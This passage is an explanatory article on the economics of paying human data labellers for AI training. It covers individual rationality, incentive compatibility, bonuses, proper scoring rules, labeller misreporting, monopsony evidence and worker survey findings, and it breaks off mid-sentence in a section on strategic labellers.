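# Individual Rationality and Incentive Compatibility in Paying Human Data Labellers

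## How labels are bought and why the payment rule matters

Data labellers attach human judgements to data so that developers can use them to train or test machine-learning models. Some labellers mark the pedestrians in street photographs. Others choose the better of two chatbot answers, or write out how a lawyer would handle a client's question. The buyer, a company or researcher, announces a payment rule, which is a formula that sets the labeller's pay based on the submitted work and any checks on it. A good rule attracts people who can do the work and gives them a reason to do it carefully. But the buyer does not see how much care a labeller takes, and often does not know the right answer. Economists treat this as a contract design problem with two conditions, individual rationality and incentive compatibility.

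### What labellers do, and for whom

Much labelling is still simple and repetitive. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) reports on interviews with ten labellers in China and Australia, most of whom did general tasks such as drawing boxes around objects in images for self-driving cars and vending machines. The leading developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, have largely moved on from such tasks. They now buy demonstrations of white-collar work, particularly in science, law, medicine and academic research, according to a Rutgers account of research by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol.

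The most basic label for training a language model is the preference label, a judgement of which of two responses is better. Developers use many of these judgements to train a model to give the kind of response people prefer. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker whose job on Outlier, a platform owned by the labelling company Scale AI, was to compare two models' answers to the same prompt.

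Other labellers write the answers themselves. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, follows an out-of-work writer under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Several hundred people on the project invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then wrote a rubric, which is a detailed list of the criteria that make an answer ideal. One task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Katya then scored real conversations between users and a chatbot on whether the chatbot followed instructions and struck the right tone. Specialists do similar work in their own fields. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reported that platforms recruit them to review AI-generated work, demonstrate how a professional approaches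 a problem, and evaluate model responses.

Labellers also correct what an AI system has already produced. *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well software finds documents relevant to expert questions with images, showed each annotator a question, an answer and an AI-generated explanation. It warned annotators that the explanation might be wrong and asked them to judge the answer from their own knowledge.

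Few of these people work directly for the developer whose model they train. The 160 US workers surveyed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, named 28 vendors as their employers. One of those vendors, GlobalLogic, hires some of its labellers itself and the rest through at least seven staffing firms. For expert work, the middlemen are platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which find and deploy credentialed professionals for developers like OpenAI and Meta, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Mercor alone was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). For cheaper work, *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) found that people register as independent "work providers" on microtask sites such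 as Appen, Clickworker and Microworkers.

The money passes along the same chain. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) report in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that the developer usually pays the platform, which keeps a fee for coordination, quality control and liability and pays the annotator out of the rest. Commissioned expert work is typically priced at the expert's hourly rate plus an upcharge. There are therefore two purchases, and their terms can differ. Katya's managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and never told her what the project was for. To a labeller, the buyer is whoever sets the labeller's pay, and the theory is about that party's choices.

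### How buyers pay, and how much they advertise

Payment per item is the oldest form. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a Venezuelan labeller in Medellín told AFP that she earned between five and 25 US cents a task across five platforms. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), a paper on memory for language models, reports paying annotators $5 for every 40 samples, which it estimated would take half an hour at most, or $10 an hour at that pace. An annotator who finished the batch in fifteen minutes would make $20 an hour, whether the speed came from skill or from haste.

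Hourly pay removes that link between speed and income. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, hired computer scientists through the freelance marketplace Upwork at $30 to $40 an hour and paid them for the hours they logged. Some buyers add a bonus to an hourly rate. *MRMR* paid $7 an hour with a quality adjustment of about 10%, based on separate validators' assessments of the labels. Since one question took ten minutes on average, a labeller earned about $1.17 for it, of which only around 12 cents depended on quality.

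Buyers can also withhold pay or end the relationship. Yang found that American platforms generally pay when the labeller submits the work, while Chinese ones often pay only after an assessment confirms that it meets a preset standard, so a labeller can work for hours and receive nothing. Yang's interviewees did not know whether a person or an AI system assessed their work, and had little right of appeal. Removal is harsher because the labeller also loses future income. Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* warns that a project may end early "depending on needs and performance". The Outlier worker in the AlgorithmWatch report had earned about $20 to $30 when an email alleged a breach of policy. The platform suspended the account and paid nothing. Such threats are part of the payment rule even when they appear in no formula, because labellers who know they can lose their earnings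 will consider that risk when deciding whether and how to work.

Advertised rates in the last quarter of 2026 ranged from about $12 to $400 an hour. The top figure comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's October reporting that recruiters were offering $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed-matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. In November Malone put the going rate for specialised professionals at $100 or more. The Mercor listing for generalists offers $50 to $60. These specialist and generalist rates are well above the national average for the trade, which Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts at about $31 an hour in early 2026.

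Pay depends nearly as much on the platform as on the profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally of public listings by the job board AITraining.jobs, shows that on 4 December 2026 the median rate for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. With roles in other countries included, the lowest platform median in that category was $12. Some of the gap must come from differences between the jobs the board groups together, so it overstates the difference in what two platforms would pay the same person for the same task.

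None of these figures measures earnings. An advertised rate applies only to the hours the platform agrees to pay for, and labellers can't tell from a listing how many such hours they will get. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and then cancelled it. Job boards also count openings rather than people, so a rare post for one attorney counts as much as a post for hundreds of generalists. The US workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey reported a median of $15 an hour, and only 30% of them were paid for time spent waiting for tasks.

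### What the buyer cannot see

Whatever the rate, the buyer pays without seeing the labeller's effort, cost or skill, and in many tasks without knowing the right answer. These determine what the labels are worth.

Effort is hard to observe because attention leaves so little trace. Katya had to install monitoring software on her computer before she could start, and such software can record activity on a screen, but a person who reads two answers closely and a person who skims them may click the same button at the same moment. Economists call this hidden effort, or moral hazard. It makes the form of payment matter, because labellers will tend to put less effort into whatever is not rewarded. A flat rate per item rewards speed, while a flat rate per hour rewards presence. Time limits also encourage speed. More than half of the surveyed US workers who had an estimated time for each task felt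 that it was often too short to do the task accurately, so a labeller who keeps to the limit has to choose what to skimp on.

Economists call a labeller's cost and skill a hidden type. Hidden types cause adverse selection, in which the terms on offer determine who applies. Buyers work hard to learn each labeller's type. Contributors to *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, needed at least four years in their occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The researchers who hired on Upwork asked applicants to name the pay they wanted. They also asked about education in a screening question without advertising that they wanted people with or near a PhD, which gave applicants less of a cue about what to claim.

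Tests help, but they are noisy. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* admitted annotators who got nine of ten trial items right. If the items were independent two-way choices, someone guessing would pass about 1% of the time, so the test keeps out people who cannot or will not do the task. But someone who is right on 90% of items would fail about a quarter of the time. Annotators who work carefully to pass the test may also be less careful by item 3,000.

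The pay rate may determine aspects of labeller quality that screening misses. In *Feeding the machine*, Surge founder Edwin Chen complained that the data he received from vendors in earlier jobs at Google, Twitter and Facebook was full of errors, made by people who were paid very little and lacked the relevant background. Chen has a commercial interest in this claim, since he sells the better-paid alternative. Yang's interviews suggest a similar problem. Companies want to keep experienced labellers, who are faster and need no training, but many leave because the pay is poor, and some companies have responded by recruiting people for whom the work is a last resort. Low pay therefore selects for people with the fewest alternatives, who are not necessarily the most accurate.

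In programming, a computer can often supply the right answer by running the code to see whether it works. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, as 凤凰网 reported, so developers have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work looks like. For a preference label, there may be no right answer beyond what people prefer. The buyer can ask a second person to check, as *Beyond Fact Retrieval* did for every item, but this costs money (validating a question in *MRMR* took four minutes, compared with ten to annotate it) and yields only a second opinion. Once pay depends on that opinion, the labeller has a reason to predict what the checker will say. If both are careful and honest, the prediction and the truth will mostly coincide. If the checker has a known habit, such as favouring the longer answer, a labeller can earn more by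 copying it, and the error then enters the data as a label that two people agreed on.

### The two conditions and a worked example

To work out when a payment rule handles all this, economists start with utility, a measure of how well off a person considers themselves under a given outcome. A labeller's utility can be counted in dollars, as pay minus the cost of effort. That cost is the smallest sum that would make up for the concentration and tedium, so it is lower for a labeller who enjoys the task, as Katya did. The outside option is the utility the labeller would get from their best alternative to this work, such as another platform, a different job or an evening off.

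Outside options help explain the spread in rates. OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models, while a project at the platform Handshake AI paid general contributors $50 or more, according to PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses micro1's records of over 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, and reports that in all four fields they earned more per hour on AI tasks than in their main job. This is consistent with people taking the work only when it is better than their alternatives, but it is weak evidence. Professionals who turned the work down do not appear in micro1's records, and a doctor who labels data at ten in the evening would probably not otherwise spend that hour working at the clinic.

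Individual rationality (IR) holds when a labeller expects at least as much utility from taking the work as from their outside option. Incentive compatibility (IC) holds when the behaviour the buyer wants, such as careful work and honest reports, gives the labeller at least as much utility as any other way of doing the job.

In an invented example that later sections also use, a labeller handles 60 two-choice items an hour. Careful work is right 90% of the time and costs the labeller $0.15 an item in effort, while guessing is right 50% of the time and costs nothing. The labeller's outside option is worth $0.05 an item, or $3 an hour.

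| What the labeller does | Right answers per hour | Effort cost per item | Effort cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | 54 of 60 | $0.15 | $9 |
| Guesses | 30 of 60 | $0 | $0 |

If the buyer pays the same amount regardless of the answers, the labeller is $9 an hour better off guessing than working carefully, and guessing gives the buyer 24 fewer right answers out of 60. Raising the rate makes the job more attractive but doesn't change the $9 difference.

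The example assumes that guessing takes as long as careful work. Guessing is usually faster, and under per-item pay labellers could use the time saved to guess at more items, so the real incentive to guess is likely to be larger than $9.

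## Individual rationality: what makes a labeller accept the work

Before labellers decide how carefully to work, they decide whether to take the job at all. Individual rationality (IR) is the condition for that first decision. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, state the condition for a company that pays people to label training data for a language model. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

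$$\mathbb{E}[u(w)] - c \geq u_0$$

Here *w* is the pay, *u*(*w*) is what that pay is worth to the labeller, *c* is the cost of effort and *u*₀ is the outside option. The expectation averages over the possible results of the buyer's checks, because labellers accept the work before they know the results.

Writing *u*(*w*) instead of *w* allows for a dislike of risk. Liu and colleagues assume that labellers prefer a certain $12 to a gamble that pays $12 on average. This seems to be true of many people, though not all. In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2026) used an experiment with 3,030 typists on Prolific, a platform for short paid online tasks, to estimate that 55% would accept lower expected earnings to get a fixed wage instead of payment per sentence.

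The worked example leaves risk aside. Careful work costs the labeller $0.15 an item in effort and the outside option is worth $0.05, so the least acceptable pay is $0.20 an item, or $12 an hour for 60 items. If the labeller's other work dries up and the outside option falls to zero, the floor drops to $0.15 an item, or $9 an hour. The buyer then gets the same 54 right answers for a quarter less, from someone who works just as hard. (Whether such a floor is fair is a separate question.)

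Both floors apply only to careful work. Guessing takes no effort, so a labeller willing to guess would accept any flat rate above $3 an hour. A buyer who offers a flat $6 an hour may therefore fill every place, but only with people who do not plan to work carefully.

### When the condition has to hold

An offer that seems acceptable to a labeller at the start can become unacceptable as they learn more about the job. Suppose half of all labellers will find a new task easy, at a cost of $0.05 an item, and half will find it tedious, at $0.25, but nobody knows which until they try it. The average cost is still $0.15, and *ex ante* IR, which applies before labellers know their own cost, holds at $0.20 an item. *Interim* IR applies once they know their cost but before any checks. It fails at $0.20 for the labellers who find the task tedious, because they need $0.30, or $18 an hour. Most platform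 workers can stop whenever they like, so interim IR better predicts who will still be working on the second day.

*Ex post* IR must hold once the results of the checks are known. Suppose the buyer checks one item an hour from the earlier labeller whose cost is $0.15, and pays $13.50 for that hour if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. A careful labeller is right 90% of the time and so expects $12.15, just above the $12 floor. But in one hour out of ten, on average, the checked item is an honest mistake, and the labeller gets no pay after putting in $9 of effort and passing up $3.

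A labeller who lives on the pay needs IR to hold ex post, because the rent has to come out of actual earnings rather than expected ones. It probably doesn't have to hold for every hour, though. Over a 29-hour week these checks would produce about $352, typically give or take $22, so the bad hours mostly average out, but a single decision about a whole balance does not. In the US survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of respondents said they had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One worker described a colleague who lost access to nearly $1,000 and got the account back two years later. For a labeller who lives on the pay, IR therefore has to hold ex post over each pay period. A buyer can arrange this with a base salary and a bonus for passing a test, as in the contract Liu and colleagues analyse, provided that the base alone covers the floor.

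Limited liability is a different condition. It puts a floor under the payment, usually at zero, so that the buyer cannot fine the labeller. IR puts a floor under the labeller's utility, after effort and alternatives. An offer can meet either one without the other, as these hourly payment rules for the same labeller show:

| Payment rule | Expected pay for careful work | Interim IR | Ex post IR | Limited liability |
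|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $6 | $6.00 | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| $13.50 if the checked item is right, nothing if wrong | $12.15 | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| $15 if right, a $15 fine if wrong | $12.00 | Just holds | Fails | Fails |
| Flat $12 | $12.00 | Just holds | Just holds | Holds |

Limited liability matters most when effort is hidden, because a buyer who cannot fine careless labellers may have to pay careful ones more than the IR floor. The excess is called a rent.

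### Costs that the formula often leaves out

In the model by Liu and colleagues, the labeller's cost depends only on how committed they are to the labelling itself. Labellers also spend unpaid time getting the work and keeping access to it, and the individual rationality condition should include that time as a cost.

TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* gives some idea of the extent of these costs. The two organisations ran it between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of the 160 respondents. They piloted the questions with union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. In the introduction, they wrote that one aim was to support organisations "working to build worker power". People with grievances were probably more likely to respond, so the results are better evidence that these costs exist than of how common they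 are among US labellers.

Of those who responded, 53% received no pay for qualification tests. Training was unpaid for 26% of respondents and for 56% of the independent contractors. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Someone paid $15 an hour for the median 29 hours a week would earn less than $12 an hour if they also spent eight unpaid hours waiting.

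Older surveys of microtask sites point to a similar loss. *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (2018), from the UN's labour agency, the ILO, covered 3,500 workers in 75 countries. They spent an average of 20 minutes an hour on unpaid work such as looking for tasks, taking tests and vetting clients, according to a summary at VoxEU. Gizmodo reported that counting this time cut their average pay from $4.43 to $3.31 an hour. That drop of a quarter is what 20 unpaid minutes on top of each paid hour would produce. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting how a dataset was labelled, cites almost the same proportional drop on Amazon's microtask marketplace Mechanical Turk, from a median of $3.76 to $2.83. These dollar figures are out of date because they predate the market for expert labelling.

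In the worked example, adding 20 unpaid minutes to each paid hour cuts the labeller's pay from $12 to $9 an hour, so the labeller loses by accepting. If the extra time is idle waiting, it costs the labeller a third of the $3 outside option, and the floor rises to $13 per paid hour. If it is as demanding as labelling, it also costs $3 in effort, and the floor rises to $16. The true figure depends on what the labeller can do in the meantime, since someone who can cook dinner while waiting loses less than someone who has to watch a queue.

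Tests add a fixed cost, which matters most on short projects. Suppose a two-hour unpaid test is as tiring as labelling, so that taking it costs $24 in effort and lost alternatives, and half of applicants pass. If those who pass get 20 hours of paid work, the job has to pay $14.40 an hour for the test to be worth taking. If they get only five hours, it has to pay $21.60. Once labellers have passed, however, they can't recover the $24, so they will accept anything above $12 an hour. A platform that lowers its rate after the test can therefore keep many of those who passed, at least until the practice becomes known.

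Unpaid work raises the floor in the same way. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about tasks that paid only if the worker made an AI model fail within two hours. If a labeller runs out of time on one such task in four, they need $16 per paid hour to average $12. Workers also abandon tasks partway, perhaps because the instructions are unclear or the page is broken. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017), workers spent 45,778 of 143,981 recorded hours, nearly a third, on tasks they abandoned and were not paid for.

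Distressing content is the hardest burden to quantify. Employers had asked 70% of the AWU-CWA and TechEquity respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A worker at the vendor Telus, who had watched videos of people dying, thought that opting out might mean having no tasks. IR concerns what labellers expect when they accept the work, and people may badly underestimate what months of this material will do to them. A signed form is therefore weak evidence that the pay covers the harm.

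### The lowest pay that labellers accept

Economists call the lowest rate a person will accept for a job their reservation wage, and for a labeller this is the IR floor. *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (Horton and Chilton, 2010) gives the classic estimate for online tasks, a median of $1.38 an hour. Horton and Chilton offered Mechanical Turk workers repeated rounds of a simple clicking task at falling pay and recorded when each one stopped. The figure is now historical, and it comes from a different mix of workers doing a much simpler task than, for example, reviewing a legal brief.

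Herbst's experiment is much newer and closer to labelling, since it used a short transcription task of the kind AI developers often commission. Everyone received $1 for taking a five-minute typing job. Most participants then chose between $0.03 per correct sentence, which brought in about $7 an hour on average, and a randomly chosen fixed wage of between $1.20 and $21 an hour. On average, 21% took the fixed wage when it was $3 or less, and 26% turned it down when it was above $10. The lowest fixed wage people would accept therefore varied widely, even for the same five minutes of typing. It is not their reservation wage for working at all, because anyone who turned down the fixed wage could still earn the piece rate.

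Some of this variation comes from things other than money. Respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey valued remote work and flexible hours, and 34% reported a disability. One had left an on-campus job after catching COVID three times. Another worked while her daughter napped because she could not afford childcare. For either of them, a better-paid job that requires leaving the house isn't much of an outside option. This helps explain why people keep accepting about $15 an hour even though 86% of respondents worried about meeting their bills.

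### Why buyers can set the wage

*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the elasticity of labour supply on Mechanical Turk is around 0.1, meaning that the labour on offer to a buyer rises by about 0.1% when that buyer raises pay by 1%. At that elasticity, a buyer who halves pay keeps 93% of the labour. If labellers moved quickly to whoever paid slightly more, the buyer would lose them all.

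They reached this result in two ways. First, they collected records of more than 600,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 and measured how quickly workers took them up. Because well-paid tasks may also be harder or less pleasant, they trained a model to predict both pay and take-up time from each task's description and settings, then compared how far the actual values differed from the predictions. Tasks that paid 10% more than predicted were taken up only about 0.8% sooner. Second, they reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random. In one, three groups of 600 workers were offered the same task, sorting product reviews into positive and negative, and 357 accepted at three cents, 351 at four and 371 at five. In another, 82 of 118 people agreed to brainstorm uses for a brick for 25 cents, and 68 of 131 agreed to do it for nothing, so some tasks are evidently interesting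 enough that people will accept them without pay.

A low elasticity gives the buyer wage-setting power, which economists call monopsony power. Suppose an hour of labelling is worth *v* to the buyer, and labellers supply *L*(*w*) hours at wage *w*. The buyer's profit is (*v* − *w*)*L*(*w*). A higher wage attracts more hours but also costs more for every hour the buyer would have had anyway. Profit is highest where these two effects balance, which for an elasticity of *η* gives:

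$$w = v \cdot \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}$$

With an elasticity of 0.1, the most profitable wage is about 9% of what the work is worth. Dube and colleagues also account for how readily workers continue once they have started, and conclude that workers receive less than 20% of their productivity if buyers use their power fully. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) reports a median elasticity of 1.4 from direct estimates across labour markets, which would give workers 58% of their productivity.

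None of this violates individual rationality, because every labeller who accepts expects to be at least as well off as by refusing. But most of the gain goes to the buyer. Dube and colleagues suggest that workers' tastes differ in ways buyers can't see, and that Mechanical Turk made offers hard to compare because workers could not sort tasks by actual hourly pay. Workers and buyers also did not bargain.

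The 0.1 estimate is old, and newer evidence casts doubt on applying it to labelling today. Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, studied 1,632 British workers on Prolific. When workers expected 10% higher pay, they worked roughly 8% to 10% more hours, though these estimates are not strictly causal. Unexpected changes produced a response of only 3% to 4%, largely because many workers did not keep track of what they earned. These figures measure labour supplied to the whole platform. Supply to a single buyer should respond more strongly, because workers can also switch between buyers, so an elasticity of 0.1 for one buyer is hard to reconcile with 0.8 or more for a platform. The different platform and period may explain part of the gap, and a one-cent difference on a three-cent task may be too small for workers to care about.

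Competition between platforms should also weaken buyers' power to set pay. In pay experiments with Uber drivers, Caldwell and Oehlsen, in *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, found that access to one rival platform nearly doubled the elasticity of drivers' labour supply. This implied that the gap between drivers' pay and the value of their work fell from 68% of that value to about 50%. Workers can also keep a substantial share of the gains when buyers have power to set pay. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, estimated that about 46% of the total gain from online gig work went to workers. Labellers with a scarce specialism and accounts on several platforms are probably better placed than Mechanical Turk workers were in 2016, but none of these studies measures the elasticity for expert labelling.

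### The pay level decides who labels

Because floors differ, the pay level affects who accepts the work. Herbst isolated this effect by unexpectedly raising some workers' pay to the $21 maximum after they had accepted a low fixed wage but before they began typing. Everyone compared was therefore working for the same fixed wage and differed only in the offer they had originally accepted. Those who had accepted $3 or less typed correct sentences worth $4.62 an hour at the piece rate, compared with $6.04 for those who had accepted between $3.60 and $9.60 and $6.56 for those who had accepted $10.80 or more.

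Fast, accurate typists probably accepted only a high fixed wage because their outside option, being paid by the sentence, would earn them more. The surprise raise had no detectable effect on output, which suggests that higher pay improved the work by changing who accepted it, rather than by making the same people try harder. The pattern held after controlling for demographics and work experience, so a buyer could not have found the better typists from their profiles alone.

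The size of the effect may not carry over to labelling in general. A good typist can see that a piece rate rewards skill, but someone with good judgement about chatbot answers may have no other work that pays for that judgement. If skill at a task doesn't improve a person's outside option, higher pay will attract more people, but they won't be any better at the task.

When labels are subjective, it matters who accepts the work, even if everyone is equally skilled. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of people labelling misogynistic tweets, notes that the wages offered affect the demographics of participants. Aksoy and Nevo (2025) found in an experiment on Prolific that pay affects who joins a study's sample, which can bias the results. Suppose that people who would work for $8 an hour prefer the shorter of two chatbot answers 60% of the time, and people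 who would not work for less than $20 prefer it 40% of the time. A buyer who pays $8 gets data that favours the shorter answer, while a buyer who pays $20 and hires equal numbers from both groups gets data that favours neither. The two buyers would train their models towards different answers even if every labeller were careful and honest.

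## Incentive compatibility: what makes careful, honest labelling pay

Pay that satisfies individual rationality (IR) gets a labeller to accept the work, but a labeller who has accepted can still do it badly. Incentive compatibility (IC) is the condition for that second choice. Let *e*\* be the behaviour the buyer wants, and let *e* be any other way of doing the job. A payment rule is incentive compatible if, for every *e*:

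$$\mathbb{E}[u(w) \mid e^*] - c(e^*) \geq \mathbb{E}[u(w) \mid e] - c(e)$$

The outside option does not appear in the IC constraint, because both sides describe someone who has already taken the work. If labellers don't mind risk, a general pay rise doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to both sides. Liu and colleagues add IC alongside IR as a constraint on the buyer's problem. The buyer chooses the contract, and the labeller then chooses the level of commitment that maximises their own expected utility.

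### A bonus that makes care worthwhile

In the worked example, a flat payment of $0.20 per item just meets individual rationality (IR) but fails incentive compatibility (IC). A careful labeller nets $0.05 per item after effort, while a guesser keeps the whole $0.20, so guessing pays $0.15 more.

Suppose instead that the buyer checks one item in ten, without the labeller knowing which, and pays a bonus *b* for each checked item that is right. Care raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 90%. IC requires the extra bonus that care brings in to cover what care costs:

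$$0.1 \times b \times (0.9 - 0.5) \geq 0.15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \geq 3.75$$

At $3.75 per correct checked item, the buyer checks an average of six items an hour. A careful labeller gets 5.4 of them right and earns $20.25, while a guesser gets three right and earns $11.25. The $9 difference equals the hourly cost of effort.

A rule can meet either condition without the other:

| Payment rule | Careful labeller nets, per item | Guesser nets, per item | IR for careful work (needs $0.05) | IC |
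|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $0.10 | −$0.05 | $0.10 | Fails | Fails |
| Flat $0.20 | $0.05 | $0.20 | Just holds | Fails |
| $2 per checked item if right, $2 fine if wrong | $0.01 | $0.00 | Fails | Holds |
| $4 per checked item if right, nothing if wrong | $0.21 | $0.20 | Holds | Holds |

The last two rules give the same incentive to be careful, because in both a right answer earns $4 more than a wrong one. But under the rule with fines, a careful labeller gains only $0.60 an hour after subtracting effort, so they would rather take the $3 outside option. IC depends on the gap between payments for good and bad work, whereas IR depends on how high those payments are.

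The $3.75 figure depends on how often labellers think the buyer checks their work. If they think it is only one item in twenty, the bonus has to be $7.50. The figure also treats care as all or nothing. In one version of the model by Liu and colleagues, labellers choose what share of items to do carefully and answer the rest at random, and each increase in effort costs more than the last. Suppose full care still costs $9 an hour, but being careful on half the items costs only $2.25 because the labeller never gets tired. With a $3.75 bonus, the half-careful labeller gets 70% right and nets $13.50 an hour, compared with $11.25 for either full care or pure guessing. If cost rises with the square of the share of items done carefully, which fits these numbers, full care becomes the best choice only at $7.50. A buyer who sets the bonus to deter pure guessing may therefore still get labellers who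 guess on many items.

### Honest reports and proper scoring rules

Labellers can fail the buyer in ways other than low effort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that they may also be strategic or ideologically motivated. Such a labeller can examine an item carefully and still misreport what they saw.

For a two-choice label, the bonus already discourages this, because a labeller who is 70% sure that the first answer is right has a 70% chance of the bonus by choosing it and 30% by choosing the other. But the buyer may also want to know how sure the labeller is, so that doubtful labels count for less in training, and a plausible rule for rewarding these reports can reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give an example in which the reward is 1 if the reported probability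 is within 0.2 of the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), 0.5 if it is further away but within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a reward of 0.3 for reporting it honestly and 0.6 for reporting 0.8 or more.

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which people maximise their expected reward by reporting the probability they actually believe. The quadratic rule does this by subtracting the squared error. If *r* is the reported probability that an answer is right, and *x* is 1 if it turns out right and 0 if wrong, the rule pays 1 − (*r* − *x*)² dollars. For a labeller who is 70% sure:

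| Reported probability | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay, quadratic rule | Expected pay if the rule subtracted the plain error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 | $0.58 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 | $0.66 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

Subtracting the plain error rewards exaggeration all the way to 100%. Squaring penalises large errors more heavily, which makes false certainty too risky. For a labeller who believes the probability is *q*, the expected pay is:

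$$1 - q(1-q) - (r-q)^2$$

The labeller controls only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *q*. But a small lie costs the labeller little, since reporting 75% instead of 70% loses only a quarter of a cent. The argument also holds only if labellers don't mind risk, because those who do can reduce it by reporting a probability closer to 50%.

The quadratic rule rewards effort as well as honesty, because a better-informed labeller has a smaller *q*(1 − *q*), but it is an expensive way to buy effort. In the worked example, a careful labeller who is 90% sure of each answer expects 91% of the maximum score, while one who honestly reports 50% without looking expects 75%. With one item in ten checked, the maximum score has to be worth about $9.38 to cover the cost of care. The careful labeller then earns about $51 an hour, compared with $20.25 under the simple bonus. The buyer could subtract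 a fixed amount from every score without changing the incentives, but some scores would become fines.

For subjective labels, the buyer first has to decide what an honest report is. OpenAI's researchers wrote that the labellers for InstructGPT, an early model trained on preference labels, were aligning it to the researchers' own preferences. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the researchers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Labellers who gave their own sincere view would sometimes have been doing the job wrong, because their view differed from the researchers'.

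Labellers may also have no view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent labellers from the data, the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Better incentives might persuade some of these labellers to think harder, but no scoring rule can recover an opinion a labeller doesn't have.

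### False claims about cost and skill

Labellers can also misstate facts about themselves. Hao and Duan cite research showing that many Mechanical Turk workers falsely claimed demographics, experience or devices to access better-paid tasks. *Mechanism Design for Cost Optimal PAC Learning* (Garg, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2012) studies labellers who know their own error rates when the buyer does not. Its example is an agency that hires editors to label legal documents and knows from long experience how good each editor is.

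The buyer could estimate error rates from past labels, but Garg and colleagues point out that a poor estimate leads the buyer either to overpay or to end up with data too weak to train on. They prefer to ask. Accurate labellers can earn more elsewhere and so cost more to hire, and getting everyone to tell the truth requires an extra payment, which they call the price of information. (Auctions that do this are the subject of a later section.)

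A buyer who sees only the labels also can't easily tell effort from skill. In *A Robust UCB Scheme for Active Learning in Regression from Strategic Crowds* (Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues, 2016), each labeller has a maximum accuracy that the buyer doesn't know, and may choose to work below it. Mediocre labels could therefore come from an expert who made little effort or a novice who worked carefully.

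A rule that deters each kind of cheating separately can still fail when a labeller combines them. Suppose the careful labeller in the worked example nets $12.60 an hour under the $4 bonus. The buyer also offers a flat $30 an hour for harder items to anyone who claims to be a specialist, trusting specialists to be careful. Doing the harder items properly would take this labeller $20 worth of effort an hour, leaving $10, so lying about skill alone doesn't pay. Guessing on the ordinary items nets $12, so shirking alone doesn't pay either. But claiming to be a specialist and then guessing nets $30. Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), in *Who and How?*, address this by specifying what people should do after a false report as well as after a true one, which lets them characterise incentive compatibility when types and actions are both hidden.

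### Labellers who want to steer the model

Some labellers may care about what the model learns. A person with strong political views might slant preference labels so that a chatbot adopts those views, even if it lowers their pay. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) models labellers whose payoff is influence rather than money.

The model runs in rounds, for instance one a week. In each round, the developer shows several labellers the same pairs of responses. Each labeller has a private belief, between 0 and 1, about how likely the first response is to be better, and reports a number that may differ from that belief. The developer trains the AI model on a weighted average of the reports and releases it. Customers' experience then shows which response was better, and the developer adjusts each labeller's weight for the next round. A labeller's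 payoff is the sum of their weights over all rounds.

Hao and Duan criticise the usual practice of giving everyone equal weight, because it never identifies the most accurate labeller. In their alternative, the new weight is:

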